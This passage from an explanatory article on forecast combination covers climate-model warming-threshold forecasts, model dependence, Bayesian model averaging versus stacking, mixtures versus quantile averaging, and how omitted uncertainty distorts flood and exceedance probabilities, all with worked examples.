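Leaving a whole climate model out of training is a harder test of structural uncertainty. The runs that Diffenbaugh and Barnes held back for testing appear to come from the same climate models as the training runs, so good results on them are little evidence of how the method would handle an unfamiliar structure. *Transferring climate change physical knowledge* (2023) treated one climate model at a time as if it were the real world and predicted it from the others. After adjustment using real observations, its networks predicted that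 warming would reach 1.5°C in 2035 (2031 to 2040) and 2°C in 2057 (2049 to 2068) under the intermediate scenario.

That study takes its ranges from the spread across networks. If they are 5–95% ranges, like those for its temperature projections, the range for 1.5°C is nine years wide, compared with 18 years for Diffenbaugh and Barnes's range on the same basis. The studies also define the crossing differently, with one using 21-year averages and the other using the average of many runs.

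### The threshold that some models never reach

The forecast for 2°C in the low scenario has a more serious problem, because Diffenbaugh and Barnes had to train the network without the climate models that never reach 2°C under low emissions. Those models have no crossing year for the network to learn from. When Diffenbaugh and Barnes later gave the network maps from three such models, it wrongly predicted a crossing before 2100 in all three.

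A normal distribution for the years remaining leaves no room for "never". The full calculation is

P(crossing by year t) = P(a crossing ever happens) × P(crossing by year t | it happens)

and the network estimates only the last factor. By 2065, one SD after its central year, that factor is 84%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rated 2°C "unlikely" this century in the low scenario, which in its vocabulary means a chance of at most 33%. Multiplying the two gives at most 28%. Diffenbaugh and Barnes acknowledge that their result does not rule out staying below 2°C, but a reader of the central estimate alone could easily miss this.

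Their next study predicted the peak temperature instead. Every simulation has a highest value, whether or not it passes 2°C, so this approach does not exclude the cooler models. *Data‐Driven Predictions of Peak Warming Under Rapid Decarbonization* (2024) gave a probability above 99% that long-term warming would exceed 1.5°C, and about even odds that it would reach 2°C. Both probabilities are for a scenario in which emissions reach net zero in the 2050s, according to Stanford University's *AI predicts Earth’s peak warming* (2024).

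With Sonia Seneviratne of ETH Zurich, Barnes and Diffenbaugh then used ten climate models to forecast regional warming and adjusted the network using a limited set of observations. *Combining climate models and observations to predict the time remaining* (2025) gave a central estimate of 2040 or earlier for reaching 2°C in 31 of 34 regions, and predicted that 26 would reach 3°C by 2060.

The 2023 forecasts for 1.5°C now look somewhat late. IGCC's *Summary of Key Findings* (2026) projects that human-induced warming will reach 1.5°C around 2030 if emissions continue at current levels, three years before the central estimate for the intermediate scenario but well within its range. The Straits Times' *Global warming hits new monthly high as November tops 2 deg C* (2026) reports that November 2026 was the first month above 2°C, at 2.05°C in preliminary Copernicus data, but one month during a strong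 El Niño does not test a forecast of long-term warming.

### Models that share code or data

Diffenbaugh and Barnes took confidence from the agreement between their neural networks' dates for crossing 1.5°C, the IPCC's "early 2030s" and a simple extrapolation of the temperature trend, which gave 2034. But the three forecasts were not independent, because the networks shared CMIP6 simulations with the IPCC's assessment and recent observed temperatures with the extrapolation. If the crossing comes around 2030, the networks and the extrapolation will both have been late.

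Climate models have the same problem. In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Knutti, Masson and Gettelman arranged models in a family tree according to how similar their simulated climates were. They found that most models closely resembled their predecessors and that some shared ideas and code with models from other institutes. Taking ten runs of each model, as Diffenbaugh and Barnes did, prevents a model with fifty runs from dominating, but two climate models with the same atmospheric code are still counted separately.

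Dividing the number of models M by the design effect gives the effective number of models. If the models' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ between pairs, it is

M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, ten models are worth 2.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 3.3.

The formula assumes equal weights, and better weights can offset some of the reduction in M_eff caused by correlation. Suppose six of ten models share code and have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, while the other four are independent. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is 0.27, so M_eff is 2.9. If the forecaster first averages the six related models and then gives that average the same weight as each of the other four, M_eff rises to 5.2.

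The exceedance probability can change even more. If the six related models pass a threshold and the other four do not, the probability is 60% when every model counts equally and 20% when the family counts as one model.

The correlation in the formula is between the models' errors, not their forecasts. Two good models agree because both are close to the truth, and a forecaster who treated their agreement as dependence would discard good evidence. For weather or river levels, forecasters can estimate ρ from past errors. No such errors exist for warming in 2060, so they have to use shared code and similar faults in simulating the past as indirect evidence. These similarities do not always matter. *Transferring climate change physical knowledge* reports the same performance whether or not the climate models shared some lineage, although this comparison could not detect a fault common to all of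 them.

### Equal weights, Bayesian model averaging and stacking

Leaving a model out gives it a weight of zero. Diffenbaugh and Barnes tested the effect of leaving out the "hot" models in CMIP6, which warm more in response to greenhouse gases than other evidence supports. A standard measure of this response is the transient climate response, the warming at the time carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. For this test they used more climate models with at least five runs each, and forecast when warming would reach 1.5°C in the low scenario. The values in the last column are based on the assumption that the SD stays at about 7.5 years, as in their main result.

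| Climate models in the training data | Central year for 1.5°C | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2031 | 45% |
| Without the 3 with the highest response | 2035 | 25% |
| Without the 5 with the highest response | 2037 | 18% |

They concluded that the forecast was not highly sensitive to the hottest models. That is fair for the central year, which moves by less than one SD when those models are removed, but the probability of crossing by 2030 falls by more than half. The full set also gave the date closest to IGCC's current estimate. One date is too little evidence to show that the hot models are right, but it does show that removing suspect models does not always improve a forecast.

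Equal weights are the usual starting point. They work badly when the ensemble contains many near-copies of one model, or a model that is plainly worse than the rest. When there are few past cases to learn from, estimated weights often fail to outperform equal ones because the estimates contain errors. Economists call the frequent success of the equally weighted average the forecast combination puzzle.

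Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given the data D:

wₖ = P(Mₖ) p(D | Mₖ) / Σⱼ P(Mⱼ) p(D | Mⱼ)

where P(Mₖ) is the probability of model k before seeing the data. The formula assumes that one of the models is true. When none is, the weight still tends to pile up on a single model as data accumulate.

Stacking drops that assumption and chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate on cases the models had not seen. With the log score, it maximises

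Σᵢ ln(Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ))

where pₖ(yᵢ) is the density that model k, fitted without case i, gave to the value that occurred. The weights are at least zero and sum to one.

Bayesian model averaging and stacking can give the same models very different weights. Suppose two models have each made 1,000 forecasts of a river's level. In 520 cases, model A gave the observed level a density of 0.4 and model B gave it 0.1, and in the other 480 the densities were reversed. Perhaps A is better when rain causes the high water and B when melting snow does, but the forecaster cannot tell the cause in advance. Starting from equal probabilities, Bayesian model averaging favours A by a factor of 4⁵²⁰⁻⁴⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, so B gets practically no weight. Stacking gives A 53% and B 47%. This combination has a better average log score than A alone (−1.39 against −1.58, where higher is better), because it never gives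 the observed level a density as low as 0.1.

The factor of 10²⁴ is also correct only if the 1,000 cases are independent. If they held only as much information as 20 independent cases, the factor would be about 3 and A's weight 75%. *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (Yao, Vehtari, Simpson and Gelman, 2018) recommends stacking when none of the models is true. In weather forecasting, "Bayesian model averaging" often means fitting the weights of a mixture directly to past forecasts, which is closer to stacking.

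Bayesian model averaging and stacking also treat duplicate models differently. If a forecaster combining models A and B enters A twice and gives all three entries equal starting probabilities, A begins with two thirds of the weight under Bayesian model averaging. The forecaster can avoid this by splitting one starting probability between the two copies. Under stacking, the total weight on A stays the same because the second copy adds nothing to the combined forecast.

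Stacking needs many cases, however. With only 20 independent cases in the river example, ordinary chance variation could move A's weight anywhere from about 35% to 72%. Ordinary days also dominate the score, so a model can get a high weight even if it predicts poorly near the flood mark. For 2°C of warming, there is no past crossing to score, so giving each family of related models equal weight seems most defensible, perhaps with less weight for models that fail to reproduce past warming.

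### When every model is wrong in the same way

Weights can only redistribute probability among the models in the ensemble. If no river model includes ice jams, a flood caused by one has zero probability under every weighting. Diffenbaugh and Barnes describe a similar limitation of their networks, which can learn to ignore a fault in some climate models but not a bias common to all of them.

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, add a term for the difference between a model and reality:

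observed value = ρ × η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here η is the model's output for conditions x and parameters θ, ρ is a scaling factor (not the correlation it denoted above), and ε is the error in the observation. The discrepancy δ(x) is the mismatch that would remain even with the best parameters and perfect measurements. Since its shape is unknown, Kennedy and O'Hagan model it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which similar conditions have similar discrepancies. Past observations narrow this distribution near the conditions in which they were made.

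Suppose an ensemble forecasts a river level of 4.0 m with an SD of 0.5 m. If the flood mark is at 5.0 m, the probability of exceeding it is 2.3%. Now suppose the models' past forecasts also had errors that the included uncertainties do not explain, with an SD of 0.4 m and no consistent direction. Including these errors raises the total SD to 0.64 m and the probability to 5.9%. The part of these errors common to all the models counts as a shared error.

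One weakness of the discrepancy term is that the data often cannot distinguish it from a wrong parameter, because either can explain the same gap between model and observations. *Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) demonstrates this with a machine whose model ignores friction. Without a discrepancy term, the estimate of the machine's efficiency was wrong, and its uncertainty shrank as data accumulated. Adding a very flexible discrepancy term was not enough to solve the problem. The estimate improved once the term included some knowledge of how friction behaves, such as that there is no loss when there is no effort.

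The other weakness is extrapolation. Far from past conditions, the Gaussian process returns to whatever average and spread the forecaster assumed at the start. The size of the discrepancy for a flood higher than any on record, or a planet 2°C warmer, is therefore largely the forecaster's judgment. The spread between existing models gives a rough minimum for that size, because the differences between plausible models show how wrong one can be, but it leaves out the faults they all share. A forecaster who cannot defend any one value can calculate the exceedance probability for several, or widen the stated range by judgment.

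## Combining the models and reading off the probability

A forecaster who has a weight and an error distribution for every model can combine them with a short simulation:

1. Draw one model at random, with probability equal to its weight.
2. Draw a value from that model's error distribution. This can be one of its bootstrap forecasts, or a draw from a normal distribution centred on its estimate.
3. If the event concerns an actual outcome, such as Friday's river level, add a random draw of natural variability. If it concerns an underlying quantity, such as long-term warming, skip this step.
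4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times or more.
5. Calculate the share of draws above the threshold. This is the exceedance probability.
6. Sort the draws. Out of 10,000, the 500th and the 9,500th mark the ends of the 5–95% range.

If the event is defined by a recorded value, the forecaster also adds a draw of measurement error. If the event is any crossing within a period, each draw has to be a whole path of values, and in step 5 the forecaster counts the paths whose highest point is above the threshold. The forecaster adds a discrepancy term for faults common to all the models along with natural variability.

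The simulation also has sampling error. For a probability of 7.6%, 10,000 draws give a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, and a million draws give about 0.03. More draws reduce only this error, not the errors in the models.

The result is a mixture, a distribution that averages the models' probabilities. Its exceedance probability is therefore the weighted average of the models' own exceedance probabilities:

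P(Y > T) = Σ wₖ Pₖ(Y > T)

A forecaster can therefore combine models that give only the probability of the event. Guerra, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Forecasting of Major Solar Flares*, did so with six operational methods that each give the chance of a large flare. Five methods gave a probability for the next 24 hours and one for the next 12, so they first converted the 12-hour probability to a 24-hour one. If flares occur independently at a constant rate, a 10% chance in 12 hours becomes 1 − 0.9², or 19%, in 24. With weights based on past performance, most of the combinations scored 5 to 15% better than any single method.

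### How the two variances add

The spread of a mixture comes partly from the error within each model and partly from the distance between models. Let model k have weight wₖ and a distribution with mean mₖ and variance vₖ. The mean of the mixture is μ = Σ wₖmₖ. For a value Y drawn from model k, split the distance from μ into two parts:

Y − μ = (Y − mₖ) + (mₖ − μ)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squares and a cross term, 2(Y − mₖ)(mₖ − μ). Over many draws from model k, Y − mₖ averages zero, so the cross term disappears. The average of (Y − mₖ)² is vₖ, while (mₖ − μ)² is the same for every draw from that model. Averaging over the models by weight then gives the law of total variance:

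Var(Y) = Σ wₖvₖ + Σ wₖ(mₖ − μ)²

total variance = average variance within models + variance between models

The formula for deep ensembles is a special case with equal weights. The law holds for distributions of any shape, but the exceedance probability depends on the shape of the tail as well as the variance.

### Five models and a threshold of 125

Suppose five equally weighted models estimate an underlying quantity at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, each with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 10. The threshold is 125, which is above all five estimates.

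| Model's estimate | Distance to 125, in standard errors | Chance above 125 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4.5 | 0.0003% |
| 90 | 3.5 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 110 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 30.9% |
| Average | | 7.6% |

The mixture gives a 7.6% chance of exceeding the threshold and a 5–95% range of 72 to 128. About four fifths of the 7.6% comes from the model that estimates 120, so the result depends far more on that model's weight than on the other four weights. Doubling that weight to 40% and giving the other models 15% each would raise the probability to 13%.

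The variance within models is 100. The variance between them is (400 + 100 + 0 + 100 + 400)/5, or 200, so the total is 300 and the SD is 17.3. A normal distribution with this SD gives 7.4%, very close to the mixture's result. The approximation gets worse further into the tail. At a threshold of 140, it gives 1.0%, twice the mixture's 0.5%.

### Averaging percentiles instead of probabilities

Quantile averaging instead averages the same models' 5th percentiles to get the combined 5th percentile, and does the same for every other percentile. In the example, the models' 95th percentiles are 96.4, 106.4, 116.4, 126.4 and 136.4, which average 116.4. The combined distribution is normal with a mean of 100 and an SD of 10. Its 5–95% range is 84 to 116, and it gives a 0.6% chance of exceeding 125, less than a tenth of the probability from the mixture.

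Both methods give the same mean, but *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) shows that quantile averaging always gives the narrower distribution, because its width depends only on the widths of the models' own distributions. Cooke (2022) proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that moving the models closer together or further apart does not change the variance of the quantile average. If the five estimates were 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200, quantile averaging would still give 0.6%, while the mixture would give 40% because two of the five models would be well above the threshold.

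If the models' distributions are normal but have different SDs, quantile averaging averages the SDs as well as the means. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) combines a forecast of 100 cases with an SD of 10 and a forecast of 120 with an SD of 5. The quantile average has a mean of 110 and an SD of 7.5. The mixture has the same mean, but its SD is 12.7 and it has two peaks.

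Howerton and colleagues argue that the choice between a mixture and quantile averaging should depend on why the models disagree. A mixture suits models that give alternative accounts of what may happen, because their disagreement is then part of the forecast's uncertainty. Quantile averaging suits models that are noisy estimates of one correct distribution, because averaging should then cancel their high and low errors.

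### When part of the spread is noise

If the models' errors are independent, the mixture counts estimation error twice. These errors would make the estimates differ even if the models were otherwise identical, so part of the variance between estimates is estimation error, which the mixture already includes as variance within models.

The model at 120, for example, may be high because its equations imply a high value, because error pushed its estimate up, or, most likely, both. The highest blood-pressure readings tend to exceed the patients' true values for the same reason. The mixture nevertheless centres that model's distribution on 120 and adds an error of 10 on either side.

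A random-effects calculation, which medical researchers use to combine clinical trials, separates the two sources. It treats the five models as a sample from a wider population of plausible models. To estimate the variance in that population, the forecaster divides the sum of squares by four instead of five:

variance of the estimates = 1,000 / 4 = 250

structural variance = 250 − 100 = 150

The calculation then treats the true value as one more draw from this population. Its distance from the average of the five estimates has two components, the structural variance and the error in the average itself:

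predictive variance = 150 + 250/5 = 200

The SD is 14.1, so the threshold is 1.77 SDs above the centre. With a normal distribution, the exceedance probability is 3.9%, about half the mixture's figure.

However, the normal distribution treats the 150 as known, and five models are a very small sample. A 90% interval for the structural variance runs from about 5 to about 1,300. A t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, roughly allows for this uncertainty. Its degrees of freedom are commonly set to the number of models minus two, which is three here and gives an exceedance probability of about 9%. With four degrees of freedom, the probability would be 7.6%.

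The mixture's 7.6% includes some noise twice and doesn't account for having only five models. In this example these errors roughly cancel, so the estimate is less wrong than the double counting alone would suggest. With fifty models, the small sample would hardly matter, but the double counting would remain.

The subtraction is only correct for independent estimation error. If the 10 came from an error that all five models share, such as a wrong baseline, it would move all the estimates together and contribute nothing to the spread between them. The structural variance would then be the full 250, and the shared error would come on top:

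predictive variance = 250 + 250/5 + 100 = 400

That gives an SD of 20 and, with a normal distribution, a probability of 10.6%. The result is the same if the 10 is natural variability that the event includes, because a known amount of randomness in the outcome does not add to the spread of the models' central estimates. A forecaster who subtracts 100 without checking its source could report 3.9% when the right answer is 10.6%.

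| Calculation | How the truth relates to the models | Chance above 125 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | All the models describe one correct distribution, and the differences in their centres cancel | 0.6% | 84 to 116 |
| Random effects, normal | The truth is like one more model from the same population, whose variance is known | 3.9% | 77 to 123 |
| Mixture | One of the five models is right, and the other four hold no information about its error | 7.6% | 72 to 128 |
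| Random effects, t with 3 degrees of freedom | The truth is like one more model, and five models are all there is to estimate the variance from | 9% | 67 to 133 |
| Random effects, shared error | The truth is like one more model, and all the estimates share an error | 10.6% | 67 to 133 |

If the models differed only through independent errors of 10, a spread at least as large as the one observed would occur about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of structural differences, and it counts against the 0.6% figure. If the five estimates were half as far apart, their variance would be 62.5, less than noise alone should produce, and the estimated structural variance would be zero. With so few models, that zero would be only weak evidence that the models have no structural differences.

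### Models that hold different evidence

Models can also disagree because each has only part of the relevant information. *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2021) analyses an outcome that is the sum of three influences. Two forecasters each observe a different influence, and nobody observes the third. If the influences are independent, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, each forecaster correctly states a variance of 2 because two influences are unknown to them.

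The average of their two forecasts is better than either, with an actual error variance of 1.5. The mixture has a variance of 2.5, including 0.5 for the disagreement between the forecasts, which is too large. Quantile averaging gives a variance of 2, which is also too large. The best forecast is the sum of the two forecasts, because each one equals the influence that its forecaster observed. The sum has an error variance of 1, lower than any weighted average of the two can achieve.

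The size of the mixture's error follows from an identity that holds for any outcome:

average squared error of the models = squared error of their average + variance between models

If each model's stated variance matches its actual squared error over many forecasts, the error variance of their average is the stated variance minus the disagreement. The mixture's variance is the stated variance plus the disagreement, which is too large by twice the disagreement.

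The argument that a mixture is too wide depends on the condition about the stated variances. In the five-model example, the variance between the models is 200, so by the identity their average squared error is at least 200 wherever the truth lies, but their stated variance is only 100. If spreads like this are typical, each model is overconfident as a forecast of the truth, and the argument does not apply.

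*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) states the equivalent result for the probability of an event, which is that any weighted average of different calibrated probabilities is uncalibrated. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two instruments each give it a probability of either 80% or 20%. Both are calibrated, and their errors are independent. When both give 80%, the odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, so the event happens 94% of the time, but the average is still 80%. When both give 20%, the event happens 6% of the time, but the average is still 20%. In both cases the average is too close to 50%.

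Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by passing it through a curve fitted to past outcomes, which can move 80% up towards 94%. They use the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution because its two parameters allow a wide range of shapes. Their later paper, *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011), extends the method to whole distributions. It also notes that plain mixtures have worked so well in practice because mixing tends to widen the forecast, and forecasts from real models are often too narrow.

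In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, Krüger (2024) finds that quantile averaging can be better calibrated than a mixture but, like a mixture, fails a strict test of calibration. Even if outcomes match each model's stated distribution whenever the model issues it, they will not in general match the quantile average.

### Which method has done better

In theory, the better method depends on the case, and the empirical results are mixed. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* compares the methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American panel of economists. The paper reports that quantile averaging did better whether the mixture was too wide or too narrow. Knüppel and Krüger tested a related change, removing the disagreement between models from the mixture's variance.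 They used two models of US inflation and 170 quarters from 1976 to 2018. The change significantly improved forecasts five quarters ahead but made no significant difference one quarter ahead. Both models' variances were already too large, which favours any method that narrows the combined forecast.

Cooke found the reverse in 49 studies that asked experts for percentiles of uncertain quantities. The experts also answered questions whose true values the researchers knew, so Cooke could test whether the truth fell within the stated percentiles as often as it should. At the 5% significance level, quantile averages failed this test in 28 studies and equally weighted mixtures in two. Only 140 of the 530 experts passed the test themselves, so most were probably overconfident. The mixture's extra width made up for this, which explains much of the difference.

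Howerton and colleagues simulated epidemics, which let them control why the models disagreed. Four models, each with a different transmission rate, forecast an outbreak in a population of 1,000 over 52 weeks. In one version, two models assumed that immunity lasts, and the other two assumed that it wanes after 26 weeks on average. Howerton and colleagues then generated outcomes under ten versions of the truth and scored both combinations on the whole distribution.

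The total number of cases depends on whether waning immunity causes a second wave. For this total, the mixture scored better than quantile averaging in 84% of the simulated outcomes. Quantile averaging gave a distribution that peaked at 1,000 to 1,500 cases, between the 500 to 1,000 expected if the disease dies out and the 1,500 to 2,000 expected if it persists. Waning hardly affected the number of cases in the worst week, because that week comes in the first wave. For that number, quantile averaging scored better in 54% of outcomes, and in 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the four models' rates.

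Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated epidemic always came from the same kind of model as the forecasts, with a transmission rate that was either one of the ensemble's four or their average. A real epidemic can fall outside the whole ensemble, and then the narrower forecast does more harm than the wider one.

A compromise is to trim the mixture by leaving out the most extreme probabilities at each value. When Howerton and colleagues added an outlying fifth model, trimming improved the mixture's forecast of the worst week in 69% of outcomes. Taking the median trims the most, and according to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated. But when a crossing is rare, trimming can remove the only substantial probability of it. In the five-model example, dropping the highest and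 lowest probabilities lowers the result from 7.6% to 2.4%, and the median gives 0.6%.

The mixture looks like the better default for models with different equations, particularly when being unprepared is worse than a false alarm. Quantile averaging suits nearly identical models, such as networks that differ only in their random initialization. When an ensemble contains both kinds of disagreement, Howerton and colleagues suggest that forecasters may need one method within groups of similar models and another between groups. If the five models formed two families, for example, the forecaster could average percentiles within each family and then mix the two results.

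### Adding river error to each weather forecast

River forecasting shows how to avoid double counting in practice. A flood forecast has to include the errors of both the weather forecast and the river model. Verkade, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating predictive hydrological uncertainty by dressing deterministic and ensemble forecasts*, tested a method for the Meuse and the Rhine that the Dutch river forecasting service has put into operation. It follows the same steps as the simulation above, with weather forecasts in place of models:

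1. Run the river model once for each member of a weather ensemble, which gives a set of river flows.
2. Put a distribution of the river model's error around each flow.
3. Average these distributions with equal weights.

The distribution in step 2 must contain only the river model's error. Verkade and colleagues therefore ran the model on past periods using temperature and rainfall observed at weather stations, and compared its output with the measured flow. If they had used the errors of past flow forecasts, the distribution would also have included errors in the weather forecasts, which the spread of the ensemble already represents.

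At St Pieter on the Meuse, the forecasting system also corrects each forecast using the model's most recent errors. This removes the error at the start of the forecast, but the benefit fades over the following days. Verkade and colleagues applied the same correction to their past simulations, so the added error grows with lead time.

A simpler method takes a single flow forecast and puts one distribution around it, based on the total error of past forecasts. In a comparison, the ensemble method gave narrower distributions, but the simpler method's probabilities agreed better with how often the flows occurred. Overall, the ensemble method performed only slightly better.

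The agreement is probably poorer because the ensemble method assumes the weather ensemble's spread is correct. If that spread is too narrow, no later step widens it, whereas total past error also includes errors in the weather forecasts. Verkade and colleagues suggest correcting the weather ensemble first.

### Combining forecasts of a date

Some users want to know when a crossing will happen. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025) studies the first hard freeze of autumn in Norway and neighbouring areas. With farmers' needs in mind, it defines this as the first day with a mean temperature below 0°C. On 1 October a forecaster has two ensembles. The seasonal one dates from 1 September, has about 50 members and runs to the end of December, while the newer one has only 11 members and stops on 15 November.

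Some members reach the end of their run without a freeze. Statisticians call such cases censored, because the crossing comes after the data end. Leaving them out would bias the forecast. If seven of the 11 members predict a freeze by 15 November, the chance of a freeze by then is 7/11, or 64%. Without the other four, it would appear to be 100%.

One of the methods that Cunen and colleagues propose, hazard blending, combines the ensembles day by day. For each day t it estimates the chance of a freeze on that day, given that none has happened yet:

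λₜ = (ω d₁ + (1 − ω) d₂) / (ω n₁ + (1 − ω) n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of members in each ensemble that have not yet frozen, d₁ and d₂ are the numbers that freeze that day, and ω is the weight on the first ensemble. The probability of no freeze by a given date is the product of 1 − λₜ over all days up to that date.

Suppose that on one day 2 of the 40 remaining seasonal members freeze, and so does 1 of the 10 remaining members of the newer ensemble. With ω at 0.5, the blended chance is 1.5/25, or 6%. This is closer to the seasonal ensemble's 5% than to the newer one's 10% because the seasonal ensemble has four times as many members left, so equal weights in this formula don't give the ensembles equal influence. After 15 November the newer ensemble has no members left to count, and the seasonal one alone determines the rest of the forecast.

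Cunen and colleagues compare this with a plain mixture, Gneiting and Ranjan's beta method, and a second method of their own, the Gaussian pool. The Gaussian pool converts each model's cumulative probability into a number of SDs, averages these, and then shifts and rescales the average with two parameters fitted to past cases. Without the fitted parameters, it gives the same result as quantile averaging in the five-model example, an average distance of 2.5 SDs and a probability of 0.6%. If the fit to past cases divided that distance by 1.75, the probability would rise to 7.6%. With enough past crossings, the forecaster can therefore estimate the width from the data instead of choosing between a mixture and a quantile average.

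Another reason to average probabilities instead of dates is that the crossing may never happen. Suppose four of five equally weighted climate models give a 100% chance of reaching 2°C of warming, while the fifth gives a 40% chance of never reaching it. Averaging the probabilities gives an 8% chance that warming never reaches 2°C. Quantile averaging, which averages the crossing dates at each percentile, gives 40%, the same as if all five models gave 40%. This is because the fifth model's crossing date is infinite above the 60th percentile, which makes the average date infinite there too.

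## How leaving out a component biases the risk

A forecaster who leaves out one source of uncertainty still gets a probability that looks as precise as the correct one. One shortcut is to ignore the disagreement between models and use only the error within a typical model. Another is to ignore the error within each model and count how many best estimates pass the threshold. The table shows the results of both shortcuts for the five models from the previous section, which have estimates from 80 to 120 and standard errors of 10.

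| Threshold | Full mixture | Without disagreement between models | Count of best estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 92.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 105 | 40% | 31% | 40% |
| 115 | 21% | 6.7% | 20% |
| 125 | 7.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 135 | 1.5% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 145 | 0.13% | 0.0003% | 0% |

Above the centre, at 100, leaving out the disagreement makes a crossing look less likely than it is. At 75 the centre is already past the threshold, and the same omission makes a crossing look more certain than it is. The reason is clearest for a normal distribution with mean μ and SD σ, where

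P(Y > T) = Φ((μ − T)/σ)

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Leaving out a source of spread makes σ too small, which moves the fraction away from zero and the probability away from 50%. If the threshold is exactly at the centre, the probability is 50% whatever the spread.

At 75, the forecast that leaves out disagreement between the models overstates the chance of crossing by only 7 percentage points, but it puts the chance of staying below at 0.6% instead of 7.6%. The chance of staying below is what matters to a government trying to keep warming under a limit.

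The rule holds for roughly symmetric distributions but can fail near the centre of a lopsided one. Suppose four models estimate 90 and one estimates 140, again with standard errors of 10. The mean is 100, but the mixture gives only a 25% chance of exceeding 105, because four of the five estimates are well below 105. A single normal distribution centred on the mean, with a standard deviation of 10, gives 31%, so leaving out the spread between models overstates the risk here.

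### Why the error grows in the tail

In the table, the forecast without disagreement is too low by a factor of 1.3 at a threshold of 105, 12 at 125 and about 380 at 145. For normal distributions, let the forecaster's SD be a fraction k of the right one, and let the threshold be z correct SDs above the centre. Far from the centre, the stated probability is too low by a factor of about

(1/k) × exp(z²(1/k² − 1)/2)

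Even a small omission matters for rare events, because z is squared inside the exponential. A forecaster who leaves out 36% of the variance has an SD that is 80% of the correct one, so the 5–95% range is a fifth too narrow. For a threshold one correct SD above the centre, the forecaster reports a probability of 10.6% instead of 15.9%. For a threshold three correct SDs above, the forecaster reports 0.009% instead of 0.135%, which is too low by a factor of 15.

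Counting best estimates produces a different kind of error. At thresholds of 105 and 115, the count comes within two percentage points of the full answer, because the spread between these models is larger than the error within each. But it gives 0% at every threshold above the highest estimate. More models would help only a little, since even with 51 the smallest nonzero share is about 2%.

### An omitted bias can push either way

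Omitting a bias, unlike omitting spread, has no predictable effect on the risk. If all five models estimate 5 units too low, the correct probability for a threshold of 125 is 13.7% instead of 7.6%. If they estimate 5 units too high, it is 3.7%. A forecaster who suspects a bias of this size but has no idea of its direction can average the two probabilities, which gives 8.7% and treats the possible bias as part of the spread.

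Leaving out a model can change both the centre and the spread. Wong, Klufas and colleagues (2017), in *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard*, estimated the 100-year storm surge, the level with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year, for Delfzijl in the Netherlands and Norfolk in Virginia. In the simplest of their four models, storms do not change over time. In the other three, the frequency of extreme surges varies with the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that affects winter storms, and in two of those the size of the surges varies with it too.

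Bayesian model averaging gave the three changing models roughly half the total weight and raised the estimated 100-year level by several centimetres. A planner who used only the constant model would have built slightly too low. Sampling error was much larger than this difference. When Wong and colleagues fitted the constant model to 11 overlapping 30-year stretches of the Delfzijl record, the central estimate varied from 412 to 490 cm, and the 5–95% ranges were 146 to 285 cm wide. They concluded that a stable estimate needs about 70 years of data.

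The combined estimate also had a narrower range, although adding structural uncertainty would be expected to widen it. The method probably explains part of the narrowing. Wong and colleagues averaged the four models' surge levels, not their probabilities, one random draw at a time. If the draws for different models are independent, their errors partly cancel in the average. The models' real errors are unlikely to cancel this way, because all four are fitted to data from the same tide gauge.

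### Best-fit parameters and the 100-year flood

A forecaster with a single model can also leave out uncertainty by fitting a distribution to past data and treating the best-fit parameters as exact. The result, called a plug-in estimate, understates the probability of rare events on average, even when the family of distributions is right and the parameter estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low.

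Suppose a river's highest flow each year follows a normal distribution with a mean of 500 m³/s and an SD of 100 m³/s. (Real floods are more skewed, but the normal case is easy to check.) The true 100-year flood is 2.33 SDs above the mean, or 733 m³/s. A hydrologist with 16 years of records has to estimate the mean and SD, so the estimate of the 100-year flood has a standard error of about 50 m³/s.

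| Estimated 100-year flood | True chance of a higher flood each year |
|---|---|
| 683 m³/s (50 too low) | 3.4% |
| 733 m³/s (correct) | 1.0% |
| 783 m³/s (50 too high) | 0.2% |

The two wrong estimates have errors of equal size, but their exceedance probabilities average 1.8% because building too low adds 2.4 percentage points of risk, while building too high can remove less than one.

An exact calculation covers every possible sample. With n years of data, the chance that next year's flood exceeds the estimated 100-year level is

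P(t > 2.33/√(1 + 1/n))

where t follows a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 16 years this is 2.0%, so the level that the hydrologist calls the 100-year flood is on average a 50-year flood. Stedinger (1983), in *Design events with specified flood risk*, gives the same result. Hydrologists had known of the problem since at least 1960, when L. R. Beard published *Probability estimates based on small normal-distribution samples*. With 50 years of data, the chance falls to 1.3%.

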